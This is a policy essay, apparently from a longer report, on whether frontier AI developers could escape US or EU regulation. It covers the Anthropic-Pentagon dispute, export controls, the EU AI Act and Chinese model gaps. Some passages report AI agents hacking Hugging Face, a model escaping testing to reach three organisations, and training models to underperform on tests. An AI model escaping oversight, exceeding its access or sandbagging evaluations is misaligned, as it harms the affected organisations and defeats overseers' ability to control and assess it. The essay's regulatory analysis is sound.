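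A strict limit on research would give OpenAI a stronger reason to leave. If a rule like the proposed SB 27 slowed its work enough to reduce revenue by 5%, OpenAI would lose $650 million a year at 2025 levels, more than twice the assumed one-off cost of losing staff. Moving to Texas could also help OpenAI avoid the limit, since California might be unable to enforce it there. Moses notes that Newsom has asked state agencies for recommendations on embedded auditors and kill switches. An auditor inside the lab would probably cost OpenAI far less than a limit on compute, so a threat to leave over an auditor would be less credible.

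## Britain's offer to Anthropic and whether a company could leave the United States

A developer that moves from California to Texas is still bound by federal law and would have to leave the country to escape it. In 2026 Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to consider leaving, because the Pentagon had blacklisted it and Britain was offering to help it expand in London. Anthropic took a bigger London office but remained an American company.

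### The Pentagon dispute

The quarrel was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote in February that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 27 February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

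The formal notice came on 4 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) said that Hegseth had used a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries and that the contract at risk was worth $200 million. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

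Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation.

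Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the government objected to limits the company had set for itself, so the dispute is poor evidence of how a developer would react to a safety law. Britain wasn't offering an escape from such a law either.

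### What Britain offered and what Anthropic accepted

In April the Financial Times reported that British officials had drawn up proposals for Anthropic, ranging from a larger London office to a dual listing, in which its shares would trade on both British and American exchanges. In *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says*, Shah (2026) reports that the prime minister's office supported the plan and that officials intended to present it to Amodei when he visited in late May. Neither proposal required Anthropic to move its head office.

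That spring Anthropic announced new London offices with room for 800 people. It then had just over 200 staff in the city, The National reported. Rowan Wilkinson, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, told the newspaper that the dispute might have sped up the expansion and that Anthropic might have been sending the Trump administration a message. She thought the company could have expanded within a few years anyway, because Britain has AI talent and relatively low corporation tax.

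The ordinary business explanation is at least as plausible. OpenAI, which the Pentagon had not blacklisted, said in the same week that it would more than double its British workforce. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to expand in London.

The dual listing doesn't appear to have happened. Anthropic's shares began trading on the American Nasdaq exchange in November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* reports that the company hired an investment platform to reach British investors. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* warned that other American-listed companies might choose not to list in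 London if they could reach small British investors this way. Neither Anthropic nor the British government seems to have explained publicly what became of the proposal.

Anthropic's registration statement for the offering, filed in October, still lists it as a Delaware company with its head office in San Francisco. In August, Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on computing from Nscale, a London firm. But the computers are in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the chips are under American jurisdiction.

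### Why a full departure would probably fail

Redwood Research cites the Pentagon dispute as the kind of event that might make a company want to leave the United States. It argues that the president could block enough of the move to ruin the company.

The essay also rules out leaving in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions out of data centres that the government could easily watch. If the company smuggled out only its models, investigators would notice a highly capable system appearing abroad without the long training run needed to produce it.

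The company's other option would be to abandon the American chips and start again with a new supply. This part of the argument is strong, because the president could press chipmakers not to sell to the company, and Huawei, the obvious alternative, produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's processing power.

Taking existing chips out of the United States is an export, but not every export needs a licence. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 required licences for China and several dozen other countries, but generally not for Britain. To stop a company from moving its chips to London, the president would have to extend the controls before the company shipped them. The June order against Anthropic suggests that this needn't take long.

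Anthropic also rents most of its computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, so it has no right to move many of the chips it uses. Their owners would have little reason to risk prosecution by sending the chips abroad for a customer.

### What the emergency powers act allows

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be the president's main tool for blocking the money and contracts involved in a move. It applies only if the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, and it covers only dealings in which a foreign party has an interest. If Anthropic agreed to transfer its business to a new British company, that company would have such an interest, and the president could forbid the transfer.

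An American company's decision to leave is not obviously a foreign threat, but Redwood Research thinks frontier AI outside American control would probably qualify as one, given how broadly presidents have used the act. Courts seldom question a president's declaration of an emergency, and in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Supreme Court upheld sweeping orders about Iranian assets.

In February 2026, however, the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research thinks an order against a departing company would be very different, because it would be a prohibition, whereas tariffs are taxes. The distinction is sound because the act's text expressly includes blocking and prohibiting transactions, but not tariffs. Still, the ruling suggests that the Court will not read the act to cover every measure a president finds useful.

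The act's exemption for "information or informational materials" could be a bigger problem. Congress added it in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to protect the exchange of materials such as books, films and news. The exemption applies whatever the format, so a company could argue that it covers a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, and that the president may not use the act to stop the company from sending them abroad.

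In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption to block Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok, because its users were exchanging informational materials. But in *United States v. Amirnazmi* in 2011, an appeals court upheld the conviction of an engineer who had sold chemical-industry software to Iran. It accepted the government's view that the exemption covers only material that is already complete when the parties make their deal. A finished model would meet that test, but a promise to train a new one for a British buyer would not. No court appears to have decided whether model weights count as informational materials.

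The exemption does not cover exports that the government controls on national security grounds. The government's safest course would therefore be to restrict the weights through export licensing and the money through the emergency act.

The Constitution also protects American companies from arbitrary freezes. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Treasury had violated an Oregon charity's rights by freezing its assets without a warrant or proper notice, though the court left the charity's terrorism designation in place. Anthropic could also argue, as it did before Judge Lin, that the government was punishing it for its views. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued, partly because the country was in an active military conflict, and in September it rejected the argument about punishment for views.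 A company might go out of business before winning its case if its accounts were frozen.

Other laws would make leaving expensive even if the president did nothing. Since 2004, an American company that reincorporates abroad has generally remained American for tax purposes if its old shareholders keep at least 80% of the new company. Because Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, it must also satisfy American securities regulators wherever its managers live.

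### Whether the researchers could leave on their own

The president has much less power over people than over property. The emergency act exempts ordinary travel, so he couldn't use it to stop researchers from flying to London. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, but doubts that what they remembered would be enough to compete with their former companies.

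Anthropic's history suggests that people who leave a frontier developer may be able to build a competitive company quickly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within about three years its models rivalled OpenAI's best. But the company had American cloud computing and billions of dollars from American investors. A similar group in London could hire good people quickly, but it would still need chips that the US government might not let it buy. It would also face prosecution if its founders took export-controlled technology with them.

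### The cost of acting against an ally

Redwood Research expects the United States to block a company from moving even to an allied country. It points out that Washington has pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings, threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China, and used sanctions to make Europeans obey US policy on Iran. It suggests the government could reduce the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting off particular services.

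The Iranian case shows that an ally may be able to do little to protect a company from American pressure. When American sanctions returned in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because it depended on American banks and investors and risked losing them if it stayed. A British developer would be vulnerable to the same pressure.

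But in these cases the United States wanted its allies to help isolate an adversary or catch tax evaders. To stop Anthropic from moving to London, the United States would have to treat Britain as an unsafe place for American technology, although the two countries share intelligence and Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models. Allies also have some leverage, since only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

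The June export order is better evidence of how much the current administration worries about allies, because it made no exception for them. But the department soon withdrew it, so it is weaker evidence of how long Washington would tolerate a dispute.

The president also might not want to keep every company in the United States. Redwood Research compares a frontier developer's departure to Lockheed Martin, a major arms maker, announcing a move to Canada, and expects public outrage. But when Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, he wrote "We don't need it". The Pentagon demanded six more months of Claude, which suggests that officials did need it. Congress could write limits on moving chips and models abroad into a safety law rather than rely on the president's judgement.

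### What happened when Manus left China

Manus, an AI company whose agent browses the web and writes reports for users, left its home country, China. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it turned Manus into a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the move let the company avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms.

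Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's main economic planning agency then ordered Meta to undo the purchase, citing national security. From the beginning of June 2026, Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). In August, Manus announced it would operate independently again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

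Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus but doesn't appear to have reversed Manus's move to Singapore. Its leverage over Meta may have mattered more than its leverage over Manus, since Chinese advertisers supplied about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Washington could put the same kind of pressure on the suppliers, banks and buyers of a developer that had moved to London.

Manus had far less to move than Anthropic would. It built its product largely on other companies' models, so it had no large collection of chips to leave behind. Its move therefore doesn't show that a frontier developer could leave, but it suggests that a powerful government can still control what a company does after it leaves.

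### Moving part of the business

A company can do some of its work abroad without leaving the United States. Redwood Research expects even a gradual move of employees and data centres to provoke a substantial backlash, but no American official appears to have tried to stop the companies that expanded in London in 2026. Those companies were also growing at home, which is easier to accept than a withdrawal.

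| Partial move | Hold that weakens | Holds that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in London | Direct power over staff and offices | Head office, data centres, banks, customers and export controls |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Physical control of chips and stored models | Head office, staff, customers and licences for new chips |
| Foreign subsidiary that trains or releases a model | Legal duties, if the law doesn't cover affiliates | The parent's head office and money, chip supply and American customers |

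#### Researchers in London

Congress could require Anthropic to report on research it does in London, because the duty would fall on the company in San Francisco. Checking the report would be harder, because an American inspector couldn't enter the London office without British consent, and a researcher who blew the whistle there would usually have to rely on British law for protection.

Moving researchers to London can also make a company more vulnerable to the US government. Another order like the one in June could bar its London staff from using its best models while their American colleagues in San Francisco kept using them.

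British law is not always lighter, either. The National reported that OpenAI withdrew from a large data centre project in north-east England, citing energy costs and worries about copyright law. Wilkinson added that some technology firms find Britain's Online Safety Act a burden. Opening an office abroad can also lead to safety testing by another government. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore's government on AI safety and model evaluation when it opened an office there in October, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026).

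#### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states offer money, land and cheap energy. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. American officials can't inspect or close such a site without the host government's help, and that government could seize the chips or any model stored there. A rule requiring American data centres to report large training runs would not cover a run in Abu Dhabi.

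A rule addressed to the developer would still apply. SB 53, for example, counts all the compute used to train a model, wherever the computers are. The US government also has unusually strong leverage over Gulf data centres, because the 2023 export controls require a licence to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. It can attach conditions about security and who may use the chips, and can do so again whenever the owner wants newer ones.

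In January 2025, in its final days, the Biden administration tried to limit how much computing power American companies put abroad. Its rule offered them a special status that would let them build data centres in most countries without a licence for every shipment. To qualify, a company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any one other country. Redwood Research describes the rule slightly more broadly, as requiring companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

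Under these limits, a company with one million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside the United States and its close allies, but no more than 70,000 of them in the Emirates. The rule would have restricted a move to Britain much less, because Britain was one of the close allies.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the many countries the rule treated as second-tier. The decision removed a limit that could have kept most of a developer's training within reach of American inspectors. It also shows that the government may prefer to spread American AI abroad, which makes it less certain that a president would resist a developer's gradual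 move out of the country.

#### A foreign subsidiary

A developer could set up a British subsidiary to train a model in Britain. American courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as the Supreme Court explained in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* in 2010. If a safety law didn't mention foreign affiliates, the subsidiary could argue that the law didn't apply to it.

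Congress could close this gap with a frontier AI law that makes American parent companies responsible for what their foreign subsidiaries do. A 2012 law on Iran already works this way. Under it, an American parent can face penalties when a foreign subsidiary it controls does business that the parent itself could not lawfully do.

SB 53 is narrower. It counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for a large developer, but places its duties on whoever trained the model. If employees in San Francisco ran the training, the Attorney General could argue that the parent was really the developer. If a London team did the work and only the London office used the model, California would have much more difficulty applying the law.

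A company would gain little from a subsidiary that existed only on paper, because the people and computers would still be in the United States. A subsidiary that could train a frontier model would need chips, and probably the parent's code and existing models. Sending those to Britain is an export, so the US government could require a licence. The United States would have the least power over a subsidiary that already had its chips, trained its own model and used it only abroad. A badly written statute could let the company run such a subsidiary lawfully, but federal and state rules on sales would apply once it offered the model to Americans.

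## The EU AI Act as regulation from outside

The European Union regulates frontier developers mainly through their sales to Europeans. Mistral is the only large developer based in the EU, but the EU's AI Act also puts safety duties on the five leading American developers if they sell there. If those duties work, a government may not need developers to be based in its territory to regulate them.

### Whom the Act covers and what it requires

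Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is. It also covers foreign providers of AI systems, the products built on models, if people in the EU use the system's output. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says this rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the law by running a system abroad and sending the results to Europe. The output rule doesn't mention models, so the Act's duties for models are harder to apply to a company that keeps its model private and sells only the results.

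The strictest of those duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, its developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses to the EU
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
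- protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Unlike SB 53, which lets a company set its own limits on risk, the AI Act requires the company to reduce the risk, and the Commission can decide that the company hasn't done enough.

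### The powers that began in August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in education and migration, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Enforcement against general-purpose models still began as scheduled on 2 August 2026. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

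The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, keep it off the EU market and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Elisabetta Righini, who points out that refusing an information request is "finable on its own". Companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact.

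The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission's evaluators demand source code, model weights and the ability to inspect and change a model's internal state while using it. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what they were testing. No American statute on frontier AI gives officials comparable access. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

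The AI Office may not have enough people to use all these powers. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### How American developers responded

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

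Meta remained bound by the Act and stayed in Europe after refusing to sign the code. The AI Office expects companies that haven't signed to meet the code's aims in some other way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A year after its refusal, Meta said it would adopt tools to meet the Act's separate rules on labelling AI-generated content, Axios reported.

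In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the Act, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own category, with fewer duties than high-risk systems. Many companies and several governments had lobbied for lighter rules, so it is hard to say how much Altman's remark contributed.

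Companies have withheld or delayed products more often than they have threatened to leave:

| Company | What happened in Europe |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data-protection regulator |
| Google | Launched its Bard chatbot in the EU two months after its wide release in 2023 |
| Anthropic | Opened its Claude website to EU users in May 2024, ten months after Americans and Britons |
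| Meta | Said in 2024 that it would withhold its new open-weight models that handle images, and excluded EU companies from the licence for later ones |

The Italian order, the Bard delay and Meta's decision show how companies behave when a large market imposes a rule they dislike. OpenAI changed its privacy information and controls to get back into Italy, whereas Meta kept some models out of Europe and went on developing them. These cases are weak evidence about Article 55, because they mainly concerned data protection and Article 55 did not yet apply.

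### Why customers discourage companies from leaving

Anderljung and colleagues relied on developers' wish to keep customers when they proposed rules on which models people may use. They called the approach promising but listed it among their uncertainties because they had not tested whether it would work for frontier AI.

Market size largely determines whether regulation from outside works. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU. If we ignore costs, it would gain by leaving only if the EU's rules reduced its worldwide revenue by more than 20%. The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide revenue, is less than it earns in the EU in two months. But it would leave a country that supplied 4% of its revenue if that country's rules cost it 5%. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that Britain faces this problem if it asks for more than companies already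 do elsewhere.

Instead of obeying the Act everywhere or leaving the EU market, a company can launch later in Europe. An EU duty to secure a model's weights protects people everywhere, because developers sell the same model worldwide. But if a company can satisfy a duty just before the European launch, that duty protects only Europeans, and people elsewhere may already have been using the model for months.

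### The first enforcement and the dispute over testing

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had escaped from testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman said the providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

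*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

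Both companies replied. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. No fine or recall under these powers appears to have become public.

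The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from testing as putting it into service. But an unnamed Commission official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

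Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial to gather data, and an accidental break-in isn't planned. The Commission has a stronger argument if the developer later sells the model in Europe. It can then ask whether the developer assessed the risks properly, and the escape would be evidence that it did not. That argument fails if the developer never releases the model there.

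### Models that stay inside the company

A developer might use a model only internally. Recital 97 says the Act's duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could rely on the statement about systemic risk, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain, and under Article 2 the duties depend on a model reaching the market.

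The Commission may learn about a model before its training ends, because a company that intends to sell the model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass the threshold. But the Commission can't order the company to stop training. At most, it can keep the finished model out of Europe, which has no effect on a company that has already withdrawn from the market. A model kept out of Europe could still hack a European hospital from a server in Texas.

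In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) list ways companies might reduce their duties under the AI Act while staying in Europe. They call this "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion, and include only tactics that obey the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose and save money.

| Tactic | Likely value to a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Run the AI abroad and have a person or ordinary software pass on its results | Useful if the company sells a service without giving access to the model |
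| Present commercial work as research | Useful until the model goes on the market |
| Publish a model under an open licence but withhold what others need to use it well | Small, because models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption |
| Choose tests that make a model look weak, or train it to underperform on them | Risky, because the Commission can run its own tests and fine a company for misleading it |
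| Train a small model on a large one's outputs, or spread training across many devices, to stay below 10^25 operations | Uncertain, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold |
| Market an education product as a general-purpose model | Small for a company that already has the model duties |
| Define a product's purpose narrowly, so that a customer who uses it differently takes on the duties | Small for the model itself |

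Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far of companies doing these things. They rely on comparisons such as Japan's use of a scientific exemption to keep hunting whales and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen is a poor comparison because it broke the law. The paper also cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, a saving that might tempt a start-up but is trivial for OpenAI. A frontier developer has more to gain from avoiding delays or keeping officials away from its weights.

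The Commission would struggle to detect some of these tactics because it mostly depends on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups urge the EU to develop its own ways to check companies' claims about compute and test results. A recall also wouldn't affect downloaded copies of open-weight models.

### What only a home government can do

| Task | Home government with a suitable law | The EU acting from outside |
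|---|---|---|
| Inspect a laboratory or data centre | Can send inspectors and get a warrant if the company refuses | Needs the consent of the company and its government |
| Stop a training run | Can order the company and its data centre to stop | Can threaten to exclude the finished model |
| Question staff | Can compel them to testify | Can question the company, but needs an American court to compel staff in the United States |
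| Regulate a model that is never sold | Can apply its law to the development itself | Has a doubtful legal basis |
| Collect a penalty | Can seize the company's main assets | Can seize assets and payments in Europe |

American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments, but the EU can still put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic because they have offices and many paying customers there. American courts can also help the EU gather evidence. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that federal judges may order people to provide evidence for a European Commission investigation, but that judges don't have to do so. A Commission official who wanted to make an engineer in San Francisco answer questions would therefore need an American judge to agree.

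The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, does not have this problem. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to a report that Bot Mutiny summarises. If the companies refuse, it can ask a federal court to order them to comply. California can also use local courts in its suit against OpenAI.

Congress has not given American officials the powers in the table's first two rows, so the Commission currently has more specific legal powers over frontier models than any American regulator. The Commission had some success using the prospect of those powers before they took effect. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos with the EU after months of requests.

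The US government can also weaken the EU's powers over American companies. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and he might do the same if it fined OpenAI. Export controls are a more direct obstacle. Under an order like the one in June, Anthropic would need an American licence before letting the Commission's foreign evaluators use its models or see their weights.

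## Chinese developers beyond the reach of US law

The EU can fine an American developer because the developer has offices and paying customers in Europe. The United States has less leverage over a Chinese developer, whose head office, staff and main assets are in China. The claim that US law could bind every frontier developer therefore depends on Chinese models being too far behind to count as frontier models.

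### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The leading Chinese models of 2026 come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). American officials tested DeepSeek V4 in April. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June and a stronger model by September. Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice that of DeepSeek V4.

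Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored about 145 in November 2025, which OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, so Moonshot was about seven months behind. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes a similar calculation from its own tests, and CAISI (2026) applied it to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

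Others measure something narrower or count differently. Britain's AI Security Institute has compared open and closed models on hacking tasks, The Decoder reports. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range for Chinese systems in a report that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation. Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores on a public ranking, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily gave a later percentage in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

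| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with the American frontier | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed ones | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier | About 8 months |
| British institute, via The Decoder | Open models with closed ones, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
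| Washington think tank, via Huxiu | Chinese systems with American ones | 3 to 12 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, via ChinaTechNews, June 2026 | Test scores | 6% |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Performance | About 3% |

The percentages don't measure how many months behind a model is. A model that scores 87 on a test where the leader scores 90 is about 3% behind, but closing that gap might take two weeks or a year.

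Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because when the leaders improve faster, a follower can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability. Epoch AI put the average gap in 2026 at four months, which corresponds to 8 points on its index. It also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier must therefore have risen faster in 2026, or in large jumps.

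How Chinese and US models compare depends even more on the choice of task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. Moonshot, K3's developer, selected 35 tests itself, and K3 beat Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12.

Hacking tests gave a very different result. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 still completed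 the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, so this doesn't mean that it could break into a well-protected company.

These results suggest that Chinese developers were about four to eight months behind American ones overall in mid-2026, less in some kinds of coding and more in hacking. Most of the overall estimates predate Kimi K3 and Zhipu's September model, so the American lead may have shrunk since. But the estimates mainly compare models that outsiders can test, and American developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their actual lead may be longer.

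Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. US law therefore reaches every "frontier developer" if the term means only the company with the best model at any moment, but at least three are beyond its reach if the term includes companies half a year behind.

### Shares of the world's computing power

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in test scores. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the combined performance of the large AI computing clusters in Epoch AI's database, and China had 15%. The database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and it counted computers by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

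Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls, a split of about 92% to 8% between the two countries. The estimate assumes a policy change that Anthropic wants, so it doesn't describe the present split.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American developers while using far less compute. They have done this partly through efficient design and partly, according to the US government, by using restricted chips and answers copied from American models. The US government can make both the chips and the answers harder to get.

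### The holds on Moonshot

#### Chips

The US licence requirement for advanced chips covers Moonshot even outside China, because guidance from BIS (2026) applies it to any company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China.

Moonshot may have obtained banned Nvidia chips anyway. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In November *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a contract for 32 servers, though Moonshot disputes the contract's authenticity. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the contract would cover about 256 chips. Those would be useful for serving customers or running experiments, but they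 are far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

#### Rented data centres

Until November 2026, Moonshot had the simpler option of renting chips that somebody else owned. Hess (2026) explained in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that US law generally did not restrict such rentals. Neoclouds are firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted European capacity to run its models for customers, but it also asked about clusters for training. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, that Moonshot was also planning a larger model, Kimi K4, and looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

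A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters in China or a Chinese parent company. The rule also covers a data centre that received its chips for some other purpose and later starts serving such customers.

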